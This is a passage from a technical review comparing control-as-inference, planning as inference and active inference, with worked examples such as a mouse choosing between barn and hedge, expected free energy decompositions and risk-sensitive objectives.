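*Maximum a posteriori* (MAP) inference finds the single most probable sequence of events and actions, such as "the left lamp comes on and the agent goes left", which has a probability of 0.5. *Marginal MAP* inference finds the fixed sequence of actions with the best average result over the possible events. "Go left" is as good as any other, and succeeds half the time. *Marginal* inference, which the exact method above uses, sums over everything, including the agent's own actions. Planning should find the best *policy*, which here is "follow the lamp" because it always succeeds.

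Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that each of these maximises the same expression except for the entropy term. Marginal inference includes the entropy of both the actions and the results. Planning includes only the entropy of the results, given the states and actions. MAP inference includes neither. In a deterministic world, planning, MAP and marginal MAP give the same answer, which may be why the differences were easy to overlook.

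Removing the entropy of the actions doesn't by itself stop the agent from gambling. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also include a risk parameter, $\lambda$, and score a policy by

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log E\big[\exp(\lambda R)\big]$$

where $R$ is the total reward. The score of the gamble depends heavily on $\lambda$, while the safe action always scores −1.

| $\lambda$ | Score of the gamble |
|---|---|
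| 0.01 | −4.88 |
| 0.1 | −3.80 |
| 0.5 | −1.37 |
| 1 | −0.69 |

With $\lambda$ at 1, the best policy is still to gamble. The penalty for believing in luck is now the KL divergence divided by $\lambda$, so the penalty for being certain of winning is 0.69 at $\lambda=1$ and 6.9 at $\lambda=0.1$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the penalty grows so large that the agent has to plan with the true odds. Levine's method, which holds the agent's beliefs at the true odds, is therefore the limiting case. In the exact method, the temperature changes both the randomness of the policy and the appetite for risk. With $\lambda$, a modeller can set the appetite for risk separately, and some might want it above zero. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, points out that exact inference has the same objective as a known type of risk-sensitive planning, whose users change their attitude to risk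 on purpose.

To test their account, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 random decision problems, small enough to compute every kind of inference exactly, and varied how much chance each one contained. Their own algorithm, *value belief propagation*, only approximates planning inference, but it chose better actions than exact marginal MAP inference when there was a lot of chance, and worse ones when there was little. In another test, an agent could give up reward to make its surroundings more predictable, so that it would have less need to react to events. Value belief propagation didn't do this and earned 1, while a planner based on marginal MAP did and earned 0.33, although it could replan at every step.

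The results on tasks from an international planning competition were less dramatic. Four of the six types of task involved almost no chance, and on those the new method was about as good as the best existing ones. On the other two, it clearly outperformed the marginal MAP planner. Those two involved more chance, but still less than the random problems where value belief propagation beat everything else.

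*Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) brings active inference into the argument, placing it among the same kinds of inference and distinguishing it by its entropy terms. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) start from *expected free energy*, the score that active inference gives a plan, which combines distance from preferred outcomes with expected uncertainty. They prove that putting this score into an ordinary variational calculation does not produce planning without the 2024 correction for the entropy of the actions. In three small grid worlds, the version with both the score and the correction did better than versions that lacked either. Active inference represents the goal as a probability distribution from the start, but it still needs a correction much like the one that control-as-inference needed.

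Nuijten and colleagues describe the 2024 correction as a penalty on plans that rely on lucky outcomes, and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the same correction as turning inference into maximising expected reward. Both descriptions overstate what the correction does if $\lambda$ is 1 and the dynamics are free to change, as the gamble shows.

Tolpin instead computes a posterior over policies only. He assigns each complete deterministic policy a probability proportional to the exponential of its *average* reward. The results of actions keep their true odds because the agent never infers them. The gamble then gets a probability of 0.02, the same as under Levine's repair.

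The two methods give different results when an agent can return to a state. In one of Tolpin's examples, the first action gives no reward and has an even chance of leading back to the start, while the second gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Tolpin's agent takes the second action with probability 0.73. The maximum-entropy agent takes it with probability 0.55, because returning to the start gives it another chance to act randomly. Tolpin also found that, in a slippery grid world, soft actor-critic walked into walls to increase its entropy.

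### Chance and ignorance

So far, each attempt at the gamble has had an independent chance of winning. Suppose instead that a single coin toss, made before the agent arrived, decides the result of every attempt. The first attempt still averages −5, but the agent now learns from it what all later attempts will bring. Over $L$ rounds, an agent that never gambles earns $-L$. An agent that gambles once and then sticks with whichever action turned out better earns $-5-(L-1)/2$ on average, which is higher than $-L$ when there are more than nine rounds.

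An agent that scores every action by its average reward ignores what it could learn from the action. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, criticize control-as-inference for this, including versions without Levine's risk-seeking backup. The agent's "posterior" is built from exponentials of reward and doesn't measure how much the agent still has to learn about its environment.

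Their test problem has $N$ actions. The first always gives a reward of 1, and the third onwards always give slightly less than 1. The second always gives 2 or always gives −2, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. Over many rounds, the agent should try the second action immediately. O'Donoghue and colleagues measured each method by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the answer. The best possible method has an average regret of 1.5. *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws one possible environment at random from its posterior and acts as if it were real, has a regret of 2. *Soft Q-learning*, which applies the soft Bellman equations to the agent's average estimates, has a regret that grows in proportion to $N$ even at its best setting, because the agent is unlikely to pick the one informative action among the many ordinary ones.

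O'Donoghue's own method, *K-learning*, keeps regret to at most 2.2 by being optimistic. It scores an action with the log of the mean exponential, the same formula that made the agent gamble, but takes the mean over the agent's uncertainty about the action's value. With ten actions, the probability of trying the unknown one on the first round is as follows, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature.

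| $\beta$ | Score by average reward | Score by log of the mean exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.0008 | 0.89 |

An agent that overrates what it hasn't tried will try it and learn from the result, which is the best defence of optimism in planning. The practical version of K-learning adds a bonus to each action's reward, and the bonus shrinks as the agent repeats the action, so the optimism fades. In the original gamble the optimism would never fade, because the odds stay even however often the agent loses. After a thousand losses, exact inference would still make the agent 99.995 per cent sure of winning the next time.

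In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) asked how to infer properly that an action is optimal. They define the event to be inferred as the agent reaching a state by optimal actions and then taking the optimal action there, and they compute its probability from the agent's actual uncertainty about the environment.

Their example is a chain of $L$ states. The last state gives a reward of either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the reward is the same in every episode. Each step towards it carries a tiny penalty, and the agent can leave the chain at any point for a reward of zero. Soft Q-learning leaves with a probability of about a half at every step, so it needs on the order of $2^L$ episodes to reach the end, or about a million for a chain of twenty states. An agent that follows the properly inferred probabilities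 may also leave at the first state. But if it takes the first step, it continues to the end, because that step could only have been optimal if the last state gives +1. It needs two episodes on average to reach the end, as does Thompson sampling.

It helps the agent here to suppose that it will succeed. The agent acts as if the good case were certain, but its probability for the good case stays at a half until it reaches the end of the chain and sees the reward. As with Levine's repair, the method works because the supposition affects which action the agent chooses but not what it believes.

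These probabilities usually can't be computed exactly, so Tarbouriech and colleagues developed an approximation called VAPOR. For each state and action, it sets the amount of optimism and the weight on entropy according to the agent's uncertainty about that pair. VAPOR learned fastest on DeepSea, a grid where the agent finds the reward only by moving right at every step and random exploration takes exponentially long. Across 57 Atari games, a simpler version matched a standard agent's best performance with about half as much play. When a fixed entropy bonus was added to the standard agent, the simpler version matched its best performance with about two-thirds as much play.

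O'Donoghue invented K-learning and took part in both of these studies, and both research teams chose test problems in which exploration is the main difficulty. O'Donoghue and colleagues say the simpler algorithms are often easier to implement and can do extremely well when exploration isn't the bottleneck.

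## How does active inference turn preferences into expectations?

The designer of an active inference agent gives it a *preference distribution* instead of a reward function. This distribution assigns high probabilities to the outcomes the agent should bring about. The agent predicts the outcomes of each plan it could follow and favours the plans whose predicted outcomes most resemble the preferred ones. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes these preferred outcomes as prior beliefs, in line with the textbook's view that goals are beliefs.

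### Four matrices

A mouse in its nest can't see whether there is grain in the barn or berries under the hedge. The discrete version of active inference, which has finite lists of states, observations and actions, represents the mouse's problem with four tables of probabilities, which the literature labels A to D.

| Matrix | Contents | For the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| A | Probability of each observation in each state | It smells grain with probability 0.9 if the barn has grain and 0.3 if it doesn't. At the barn or the hedge, it always sees whether there is food. |
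| B | Probability of each next state after each action | Setting out for the barn or the hedge always gets it there. |
| C | Preferred outcomes | Food 0.9, no food 0.1 |
| D | Starting beliefs about the state | Grain in the barn 0.75, berries under the hedge 0.5 |

In *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023) describe a generative model with A, B, D and a further table, E, for the agent's prior tendency to take each action, and remark that it has "no concept of 'preference' and 'goal'". The agent can learn A, B and D by counting which observations went with which states and which states followed which actions. C usually stays as the designer set it.

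### Perception

The mouse smells grain, so it has to revise its probability of grain in the barn, which was 0.75. It does this by lowering its *variational free energy*:

$$F=\sum_s q(s)\big[\ln q(s)-\ln p(o,s)\big]$$

Here $q(s)$ is the probability the mouse currently gives to state $s$, and $p(o,s)$ is the joint probability of the observation and the state under its model, calculated from D and A. Paul and colleagues explain that $F$ is an upper bound on the *surprise* of the observation, $-\ln p(o)$, which is high when the observation is improbable under the model. $F$ equals the surprise when $q$ is the posterior from Bayes' rule.

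The mouse's model gives the smell a probability of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so its surprise is 0.288 nats. If the mouse ignored the smell and kept its probability of grain at 0.75, $F$ would be 0.380. Raising that probability to 0.9 brings $F$ down to its minimum, 0.288. Bayes' rule gives 0.9 directly, but with thousands of states the mouse would have to settle for the best approximation it could find.

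The same quantity can be split into two parts:

$$F=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big)}_{\text{complexity}}-\underbrace{E_q\big[\ln p(o\mid s)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Complexity measures how much the agent's beliefs have changed, and accuracy measures how well its new beliefs predict what it observed. Of the mouse's 0.288, 0.073 is complexity and the other 0.215 comes from the smell, which the mouse still can't fully predict. After an action, the agent uses B to predict the next state from its current beliefs, and this prediction becomes the prior for the next observation.

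C plays no part in any of this. The mouse would arrive at 0.9 whether it wanted grain or not.

### Scoring the plans

To plan, the mouse predicts what it will observe under each plan $u$, a fixed sequence of actions, and gives the plan a score, its *expected free energy*:

$$G(u)=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(o\mid u)\,\|\,p(o\mid C)\big)}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{E_{q(s\mid u)}\big[H\big(p(o\mid s)\big)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

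Plans with lower scores are better. *Risk* here means how far the outcomes the agent predicts are from the ones it prefers, not risk in the gambler's sense. *Ambiguity* is how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the state, so a plan that takes the agent into fog has high ambiguity.

The mouse can go to the barn or to the hedge. There is no ambiguity in either plan, because the mouse will see for certain whether there is food. The barn gives food with probability 0.9, which matches C exactly, so its risk is 0. The hedge gives food with probability 0.5, and its risk is

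$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx0.51$$

The agent converts the scores into probabilities with a *softmax*, which takes the exponential of each negated score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The exponentials are 1 for the barn and 0.6 for the hedge, so the mouse goes to the barn with probability 0.62 and to the hedge with probability 0.38.

The mouse's choice is not very decisive, considering how much better the barn is. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) multiplies the scores by an inverse temperature before taking the softmax, which works as it does in control-as-inference. With an inverse temperature of 5, the mouse chooses the barn with probability 0.93.

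Suppose the garden also has a bird table that is never empty. A mouse that assigned food a higher utility than no food would go there. The active inference mouse gives the bird table a risk of $\ln(1/0.9)$, or 0.105, which is higher than the barn's 0, because its preferences put the probability of food at 0.9, and the barn matches that exactly. Given all three plans, it goes to the barn with probability 0.40, the bird table 0.36 and the hedge 0.24.

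The 0.9 in C is therefore both a probability for the agent to match and a measure of how much it wants food. Making the preference more extreme mostly removes the oddity. If C gives food a probability of 0.999, the bird table's risk falls to 0.001 and the barn's rises to 0.37.

For longer plans, the agent scores each future step and adds up the scores. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, also subtract a plan's variational free energy, which measures how well the plan accounts for the observations so far. This matters in their simulations because the agents have no record of their past actions and have to infer which plan they have been following. For each possible action, the agent then adds up the probabilities of all the plans that include that action at the current step, and it takes the action with the highest total. After receiving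 a new observation, it repeats the process.

### The value of finding out

Researchers often write the same score in another way:

$$G(u)=-\underbrace{E_{q(o\mid u)}\big[\ln p(o\mid C)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}}-\underbrace{E_{q(o\mid u)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid o,u)\,\|\,q(s\mid u)\big)\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

*Pragmatic value* is the average log preference for the observations the agent expects, so it is close to an expected utility. *Epistemic value* is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs.

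| Plan | Risk | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Score, $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barn | 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Hedge | 0.51 | −1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Bird table | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

The bird table has more pragmatic value than the barn, but the barn is the better choice overall because a trip there would show the mouse whether there is any grain, whereas it already knows what it will find at the bird table.

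A separate cue shows the effect of information more clearly. The farmer's tractor is equally likely to be in the north field or the south field, and the mouse doesn't care which. Two paths leave the nest, and either can take the mouse to the barn or the hedge. On the front path, the mouse can hear which field the tractor is in. On the back path, an echo makes the sound equally likely to come from either side, wherever the tractor is. The mouse has no preference about where sounds come from, so both paths have the same pragmatic value. On the front path, though, the mouse learns which of two equally likely fields the tractor is in, and that information is worth $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If the paths are otherwise equal, the mouse takes the front path with probability two-thirds.

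Active inference measures food and information in the same units, so the mouse can trade one for the other. If the front path now leads only to the hedge and the back path only to the barn, their scores are 0.51 and 0.69. The mouse is slightly more likely to take the front path (probability 0.55) to find out where a tractor is, even though the back path offers a much better chance of food. This would be true even if the mouse could never use the information. In expected utility theory, by contrast, information has value only if it might lead the agent to act differently.

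Curiosity of this kind doesn't always make an agent explore. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote simulated an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source could be full or empty, and the agent could tell only by standing on it. Every move used energy, and the agent died when it ran out. The preference distribution gave every state the same probability except zero energy, which had a low one. The active inference agents mostly stayed around one food source, which was the best place both to eat and to get clear observations. Agents that had no preferences and maximised the variety of their future paths kept switching between the two sources.

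### When the two forms agree

Both forms gave the same scores for the mouse. In general, information gain equals the entropy of the observations the agent predicts minus the ambiguity:

$$\text{epistemic value}=H\big(q(o\mid u)\big)-E_{q(s\mid u)}\big[H\big(p(o\mid s)\big)\big]$$

Substituting this into the formula with pragmatic and epistemic value gives risk plus ambiguity. The step relies on Bayes' rule, so it works if the agent uses the same matrix A to predict its observations and its future changes of belief.

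Risk over states and risk over observations can differ when the designer sets preferences over states instead of observations. Suppose the mouse has a cold, and smells grain with probability 0.6 when there is grain and 0.4 when there isn't. If its preferred probability of grain being there is 0.9, its preferred probability of smelling grain is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. A plan with an even chance of grain also gives an even chance of smelling it. The plan's risk is 0.51 over states but only 0.013 over observations, so the mouse has a much stronger reason to avoid it if it wants grain than if it wants to smell grain.

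Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that the score with risk over states is never lower than the score with risk over observations, if both use the same likelihood mapping A. The two are equal if the observation always reveals the state.

Dropping parts of the score gives older methods. De Vries and colleagues note in the 2025 version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* that the score becomes KL control without the information-seeking terms, and Bayesian experimental design, which chooses the experiment expected to be most informative, without the risk term.

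### Where does the score come from?

Active inference assumes that the agent's prior favours plans with low expected free energy, meaning that the agent expects to follow such plans before it looks at any evidence about them. The usual argument is that agents lower their variational free energy when they perceive, so they should also act to keep it low in future, and that since they don't know what they will observe, they have to minimise its expected value.

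Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) show in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the last step, averaging variational free energy over the observations an agent expects, gives what they call the *free energy of the future* rather than expected free energy. Its complexity term penalizes the agent for expecting to learn something. Expected free energy is this quantity minus the expected information gain, so somebody has to add the agent's curiosity separately. In the tractor example, the free energy of the future is 0.69 for both paths, so the mouse has no reason to prefer the front one. Millidge and colleagues also argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration.

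An alternative to expected free energy scores plans by the KL divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. This score still rewards gaining information, and the same formula serves for perception and planning. But someone who doubts that agents should minimise expected free energy could also ask why they should minimise this divergence.

Champion and colleagues asked whether four formulas for expected free energy in the literature all follow from one definition. If the definition is risk over observations plus ambiguity, all four follow, but in their view nobody has rigorously justified that definition. Defining expected free energy as risk over states plus ambiguity can be justified by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states at some future time, but then only two of the four formulas follow.

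The derivation of all four also restricts what the agent can want, because its preferences over observations must be the ones that A produces from its preferences over states. Take the mouse with a cold again, and suppose its designer wants it to smell grain with probability 0.8. The matching preferences over states would be 2 for grain and −1 for no grain, which can't be probabilities. Even a barn that always had grain would produce the smell only 60 per cent of the time. The derivation therefore allows only preferred probabilities of smelling grain between 0.4 and 0.6.

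Champion and colleagues first said that the agent "cannot have arbitrary prior preferences over observations". In a revised version, they limit this claim to agents that need both kinds of preference, and note that working programs with only one kind clearly exist. The problem is in the derivation, and if an agent only uses the formula, its designer can freely set how often it prefers to smell grain.

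They also found that some earlier papers had confused the agent's preferences with its predictions, because both were written $P(o)$. Smelling grain raised the mouse's probability of finding food in the barn from 0.75 to 0.9 but didn't change its preference for food, so one symbol can't stand for both. Champion and colleagues keep the preferences out of the generative model, in a separate *target distribution*. In their account, a preference is a probability distribution but is not one of the agent's predictions.

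In 2023 Friston and colleagues offered a derivation of expected free energy from physics, for systems with almost no random fluctuations. As Champion and colleagues point out, each state of such a system has its own clear observation, so the ambiguity term is redundant. Friston and colleagues keep the term in applications so that the agent will seek out unambiguous situations. That is a reasonable design choice, but the derivation doesn't justify it for agents whose observations are ambiguous, such as a mouse with a cold.

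De Vries and colleagues tried to derive expected free energy from ordinary variational free energy. They still minimised variational free energy but added factors to the generative model. One is the preference distribution. The others, which they call *epistemic priors*, favour plans that keep many future states open, states that produce predictable observations, and observations from which the agent would learn about the model's parameters. With these factors, the variational free energy equals the average expected free energy of the plans plus a complexity cost.

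The mouse's two plans show how the first epistemic prior, the prior over plans, works. If the preference distribution is the only extra factor, and the mouse's predictions match the odds in its model, the barn scores 0.33 and the hedge 1.20, which are the plans' pragmatic values with the sign reversed. This prior then subtracts the entropy of each plan's results, 0.33 for the barn and 0.69 for the hedge, leaving the familiar 0 and 0.51.

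This shows that planning by expected free energy can be written as minimising variational free energy. It is weaker evidence that an agent which minimises variational free energy must plan this way. The 2026 version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* states that the epistemic priors are constructed so that the sum equals expected free energy. Unlike ordinary priors, which are beliefs the agent has before it starts to calculate, these priors also depend on the posterior it is trying to compute. The agent therefore has to search for a posterior that is consistent with the priors that posterior produces.

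The epistemic priors do change what an agent does. In a T-shaped maze, a cue at the bottom showed which arm held a reward. Over 200 episodes, agents with the epistemic priors always visited the cue and always chose the correct arm. Two kinds of agent without them never visited the cue, and chose correctly 48 and 52 per cent of the time. In a larger task, where an agent had to find a key and unlock a door, agents with the epistemic priors succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes. Agents without them but with the 2024 correction for the entropy of the actions had the same success rate. The key and the door came into view as the agent moved around, so it didn't need an extra incentive to look for information.

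It also matters whether a plan can react to new information. In a maze where actions could fail at random, an agent using the standard method, which scores fixed sequences of actions, visited the cue in only 66 per cent of episodes. As with the lamp and the two doors, a fixed sequence can't respond to what the cue shows, so the method undervalues looking at it. An agent with the epistemic priors and a policy that could react to each state always visited the cue and always reached the right goal.

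### Soft goals, hard goals and intermediate goals

Whichever derivation one accepts, the designer still has to choose C. Torresan and colleagues observe that researchers have hardly studied how this choice affects an agent, and they tested its effect on a 3 × 3 grid with no obstacles. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. It can see exactly where it is, so A is known and simple, but it has to learn B, the effect of each move.

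Each episode had five steps, counting the start, so an agent made four moves. Of the 256 possible plans, only six reach the goal (two moves down and two to the right, in any order). The researchers compared four kinds of agent, running ten of each kind for 200 episodes each.

Agents with *hard goals* had nearly all of their preference probability on one tile, while agents with *soft goals* had it spread out, with more on tiles closer to the target. Some agents also had intermediate goals, a technique called *goal shaping*. These agents had a different preference distribution for each step, and together the distributions marked out a route to the corner. The others had a single distribution for the whole episode.

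| | With intermediate goals | Without intermediate goals |
|---|---|---|
| Hard goal | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the 8th on | Sharp drop around episode 50, then recovery; at the goal 14.2% of the time |
| Soft goal | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 | Larger drop around episode 50, then recovery; at the goal 15% of the time |

After the drop, at least 60 per cent of the agents without intermediate goals reached the corner in most episodes. The percentages in the table look low partly because the corner is four moves away, so even a perfect agent would be there for only one step in five. It's hard to conclude much from the small difference between 15 and 14.2 per cent, with ten agents of each kind on one tiny grid. The advantage of intermediate goals is much larger.

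Agents without intermediate goals often gave good scores to plans that failed. Torresan and colleagues attribute this to the risk term. An agent that has rarely tried a plan doesn't know where it leads, so its prediction is spread over many tiles. When the preference is sharply peaked, the risk term penalizes this spread-out prediction less than a confident prediction of the wrong tile.

Suppose a hard goal assigns a probability of 0.92 to the corner and 0.01 to each of the other eight tiles. The risk for a step is 0.08 if the agent is sure it will be on the corner, 4.6 if it is sure it will be on a particular other tile, and 1.9 if it has no idea where it will be. A successful four-step plan that spends three steps on other tiles before reaching the corner has a total risk of 13.9. A four-step plan the agent knows nothing about has a total of 7.6, so risk alone favors it over the successful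 plan. Intermediate goals that match the successful route at every step lower that route's total to 0.33, well below that of the unknown plan.

Two other parts of the method reduce the effect of this mistake. An unfamiliar plan has a high variational free energy, which lowers its probability. The agent also adds up the probabilities of all the plans that recommend each action, so it usually still moves down or right even when the most probable plan is a bad one. Trying a bad plan teaches the agent where it leads, so the risk term encourages exploration, as do the novelty terms, which reward plans that would improve the agent's estimates of A and B. Torresan and colleagues suggest that softer goals make the mistake less likely.

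The agents with intermediate goals succeeded more often but learned less about the grid. They settled on one of the six routes, so they had little reason to find out where other moves led. The agents without intermediate goals discovered all six routes and learned more of B. Torresan and colleagues think these agents might cope better if something blocked one of the routes, though they didn't test this.

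All forty agents kept C fixed while their experience changed B, so they have functional separation. But C did not always contain only a goal. The agents with intermediate goals did well partly because the designers had worked out a route to the corner and put it into the preferences. The route depends on facts about the grid, which the other agents had to learn through B. If a wall appeared across the route, an agent with intermediate goals could learn this from experience, but it would still prefer the tiles behind the wall.

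## Do the two frameworks store the goal in the same place?

Control-as-inference represents the goal by adding a success variable to the agent's model, whereas active inference adds no variable and expresses the goal as preferred probabilities of observations. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that this is the main difference between the two frameworks. In their view, control-as-inference keeps an accurate model of the world separate from the goal, while active inference mixes the goal into the model, which biases the agent's perception towards what it wants.

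### The objectives term by term

Take one future step and a fixed plan $u$ in a partially observed problem like the mouse's. The control-as-inference agent looks for the plan that minimises

$$L(u)=-\underbrace{E_{q(o\mid u)}\big[r(o)\big]}_{\text{expected reward}}+\underbrace{E_{q(s\mid u)}\big[H\big(p(o\mid s)\big)\big]}_{\text{observation ambiguity}}$$

and the active inference agent looks for the plan that minimises

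$$G(u)=-\underbrace{E_{q(o\mid u)}\big[\ln p(o\mid C)\big]}_{\text{expected log preference}}-\underbrace{E_{q(o\mid u)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid o,u)\,\|\,q(s\mid u)\big)\big]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

Control-as-inference usually attaches rewards to states and actions, but attaching them to observations makes the two frameworks easier to compare. Two more terms can appear, depending on what the agent chooses and what it may change.

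| Term | What it measures | Control-as-inference | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward or log preference | How good the outcomes are | Yes | Yes |
| Action divergence | How far a policy departs from the agent's default actions | Yes, for policies | Yes, for policies |
| State divergence | How far the predicted states depart from the true dynamics | Yes, unless the dynamics are held fixed | No |
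| Observation ambiguity | How noisy the observations would be in a known state | Yes | Not as a separate term |
| Information gain | How much the agent expects to learn about the state | No | Yes |

Millidge and colleagues remove the state divergence with Levine's repair, because the agent would otherwise plan on being lucky.

Their formula for turning rewards into preferences appears to have a misprint. It makes the *logarithm* of the preference distribution, rather than the distribution itself, proportional to $\exp(r)$. As printed, the log preference for a reward of −10 would be only 0.37 lower than for a reward of −1, since $e^{-1}$ is 0.37 and $e^{-10}$ is almost zero. Nuijten and colleagues give the relation in its usual form, $\hat p(o)\propto\exp(r(o))$, which makes the log preference equal to the reward plus a constant. The signs in the paper's formulas for expected free energy also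 change from one line to the next. Starting from the definitions avoids both problems.

Suppose the mouse's reward is its log preference, −0.11 for food and −2.30 for no food. Under control-as-inference, the bird table that is never empty scores 0.11, the barn 0.33 and the hedge 1.20. Lower is better, so the mouse favours the bird table (probability 0.47). The active inference mouse preferred the barn because its odds match the mouse's preferences, but control-as-inference doesn't reward matching. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, later called the two kinds of objective evidence objectives and divergence objectives. He treated the difference between them as crucial to understanding exploration.

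The tractor example shows how the last two terms in the table differ. The mouse can hear which field the tractor is in from the front path, but not from the back path, where there is an echo. Suppose there is also a tunnel where the mouse hears nothing, and that the mouse has no preference among the sounds or between sound and silence.

| Path | Ambiguity | Information gain | Probability, control-as-inference | Probability, active inference |
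|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Back | 0.69 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Tunnel | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Both mice prefer the front path to the back path by the same ratio. They disagree about the tunnel, where the observations are perfectly clear but the mouse learns nothing from them.

Millidge and colleagues' claim that ambiguity is absent from active inference is true only of this way of writing the score. When $G$ is written as risk plus ambiguity, it penalises ambiguity as well. If the reward is the log preference, $L$ exceeds $G$ by the entropy of the observations the agent predicts, so the difference is that an active inference agent gets credit for expecting varied observations.

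The ambiguity term in control-as-inference also depends on treating the observation as something the agent has already seen. A planner hasn't seen its future observations. If it infers them along with the future states, the probabilities $p(o\mid s)$ appear in both distributions in the KL divergence and cancel, which removes the ambiguity term. The control-as-inference mouse would then be indifferent among all three paths.

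### Moving the bias

To find out how much depends on where the goal goes, Millidge and colleagues moved it. The joint probability of an observation and a state can be split in two ways:

$$p(o,s)=p(s\mid o)\,p(o)=p(o\mid s)\,p(s)$$

Active inference normally puts the bias in $p(o)$, the prior over observations. Their variant puts it in $p(o\mid s)$, the likelihood, and the objective for a policy becomes

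$$-E_q\big[\ln\tilde p(o\mid s)\big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s_t)\,\|\,p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)+E_q\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(a\mid s)\,\|\,p(a\mid s)\big)\big]$$

where the tilde marks the biased distribution. The second and third terms are the state and action divergences. Control-as-inference for a fully observed problem has the same two, and its first term is $-E_q[\ln p(O=1\mid s,a)]$. If the designer sets $\ln\tilde p(o\mid s)$ equal to $\ln p(O=1\mid s,a)$, which is the reward, the two objectives are identical.

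We can check this with the robot vacuum cleaner. In the kitchen, its biased likelihoods would be 0.368 for sweeping the open floor and 0.135 for sweeping under the table. Sweeping the open floor with probability 0.73 gives an expected cost of 1.27 and an action divergence of 0.11, for a total of 1.38. No policy has a lower total, and Bayes' rule gave the same policy when the vacuum assumed success.

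Information gain disappears in this variant for a reason that Bayes' rule makes plain:

$$\ln p(o\mid s)=\ln p(o)+\ln\frac{p(s\mid o)}{p(s)}$$

(The paper prints the fraction upside down.) The average of the last term is the information gain. When the designer fixes $p(o)$, the last term can still vary, so the agent can improve its score by learning. It can't do this when the designer fixes $p(o\mid s)$ instead.

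The equivalence holds between the active inference variant in a partially observed problem and control-as-inference in a fully observed one. The mouse's table A records that grain produces a smell nine times in ten. If the designer fills that table with probabilities of success instead, the mouse can no longer use a smell to work out whether there is grain. Millidge and colleagues write that the encoding of value has "hijacked" the observations, and that active inference therefore has one fewer degree of freedom than control-as-inference.

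### Does the goal bias perception?

The barn has grain or it doesn't, and the mouse smells grain or it doesn't. A probability distribution over these four combinations has three free numbers, because the four probabilities must add up to 1. The mouse's prior probability of grain (0.75) and its two probabilities of smelling grain (0.9 and 0.3) determine all three. A preferred probability of smelling grain would be a fourth number, so a single distribution can't include it without dropping one of the others.

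Control-as-inference represents the fourth number with its extra variable, but the standard implementation of active inference also represents it, in matrix C, which the agent uses only to score its plans. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) describes the same separation, although it writes $p(\tilde o)$ for both the evidence in the perception formula and the preferences in the planning formula (the tilde marks a sequence). Champion and colleagues complained about this confusion of symbols. In the program, the two quantities are separate. Millidge and colleagues' reading fits the biased distribution in their equations better than it fits an agent with matrices A to D.

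Multiplying the preferences into the model doesn't necessarily bias perception. If the mouse has already smelled grain, its preference for that smell multiplies the probabilities of "grain" and "no grain" by the same number, which cancels, so the mouse still arrives at 0.9. Only a preference about something the mouse has not yet observed can change its beliefs about the barn.

Suppose the mouse plans to go to the barn, and its model includes a preference of 0.9 to 0.1 for finding food there. Grain followed by food then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and no grain followed by no food has a weight of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Normalising these gives grain a probability of 0.988. The mouse has become more confident that the barn has grain because it wants to eat, which is the same wishful thinking as the gambler's.

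### Two kinds of free energy

Whether this happens depends on how the designer combines the preferences with the model. Gottwald and Braun explain why the theory leaves that choice open. They argue that the literature uses "free energy" for two different things.

*Free energy from constraints* is a trade-off between a quantity of interest, such as reward or cost, and uncertainty. Suppose all we know about the vacuum is that its jobs in the kitchen use 1.27 units of battery on average, and that sweeping the open floor uses 1 unit while sweeping under the table uses 2. The least committal policy that fits this is to sweep the open floor with probability 0.73. If the average were 1.12, the probability would be 0.88. The constraint determines the weight on uncertainty, called the temperature, which is 1 for the first average and 0.5 for the second.

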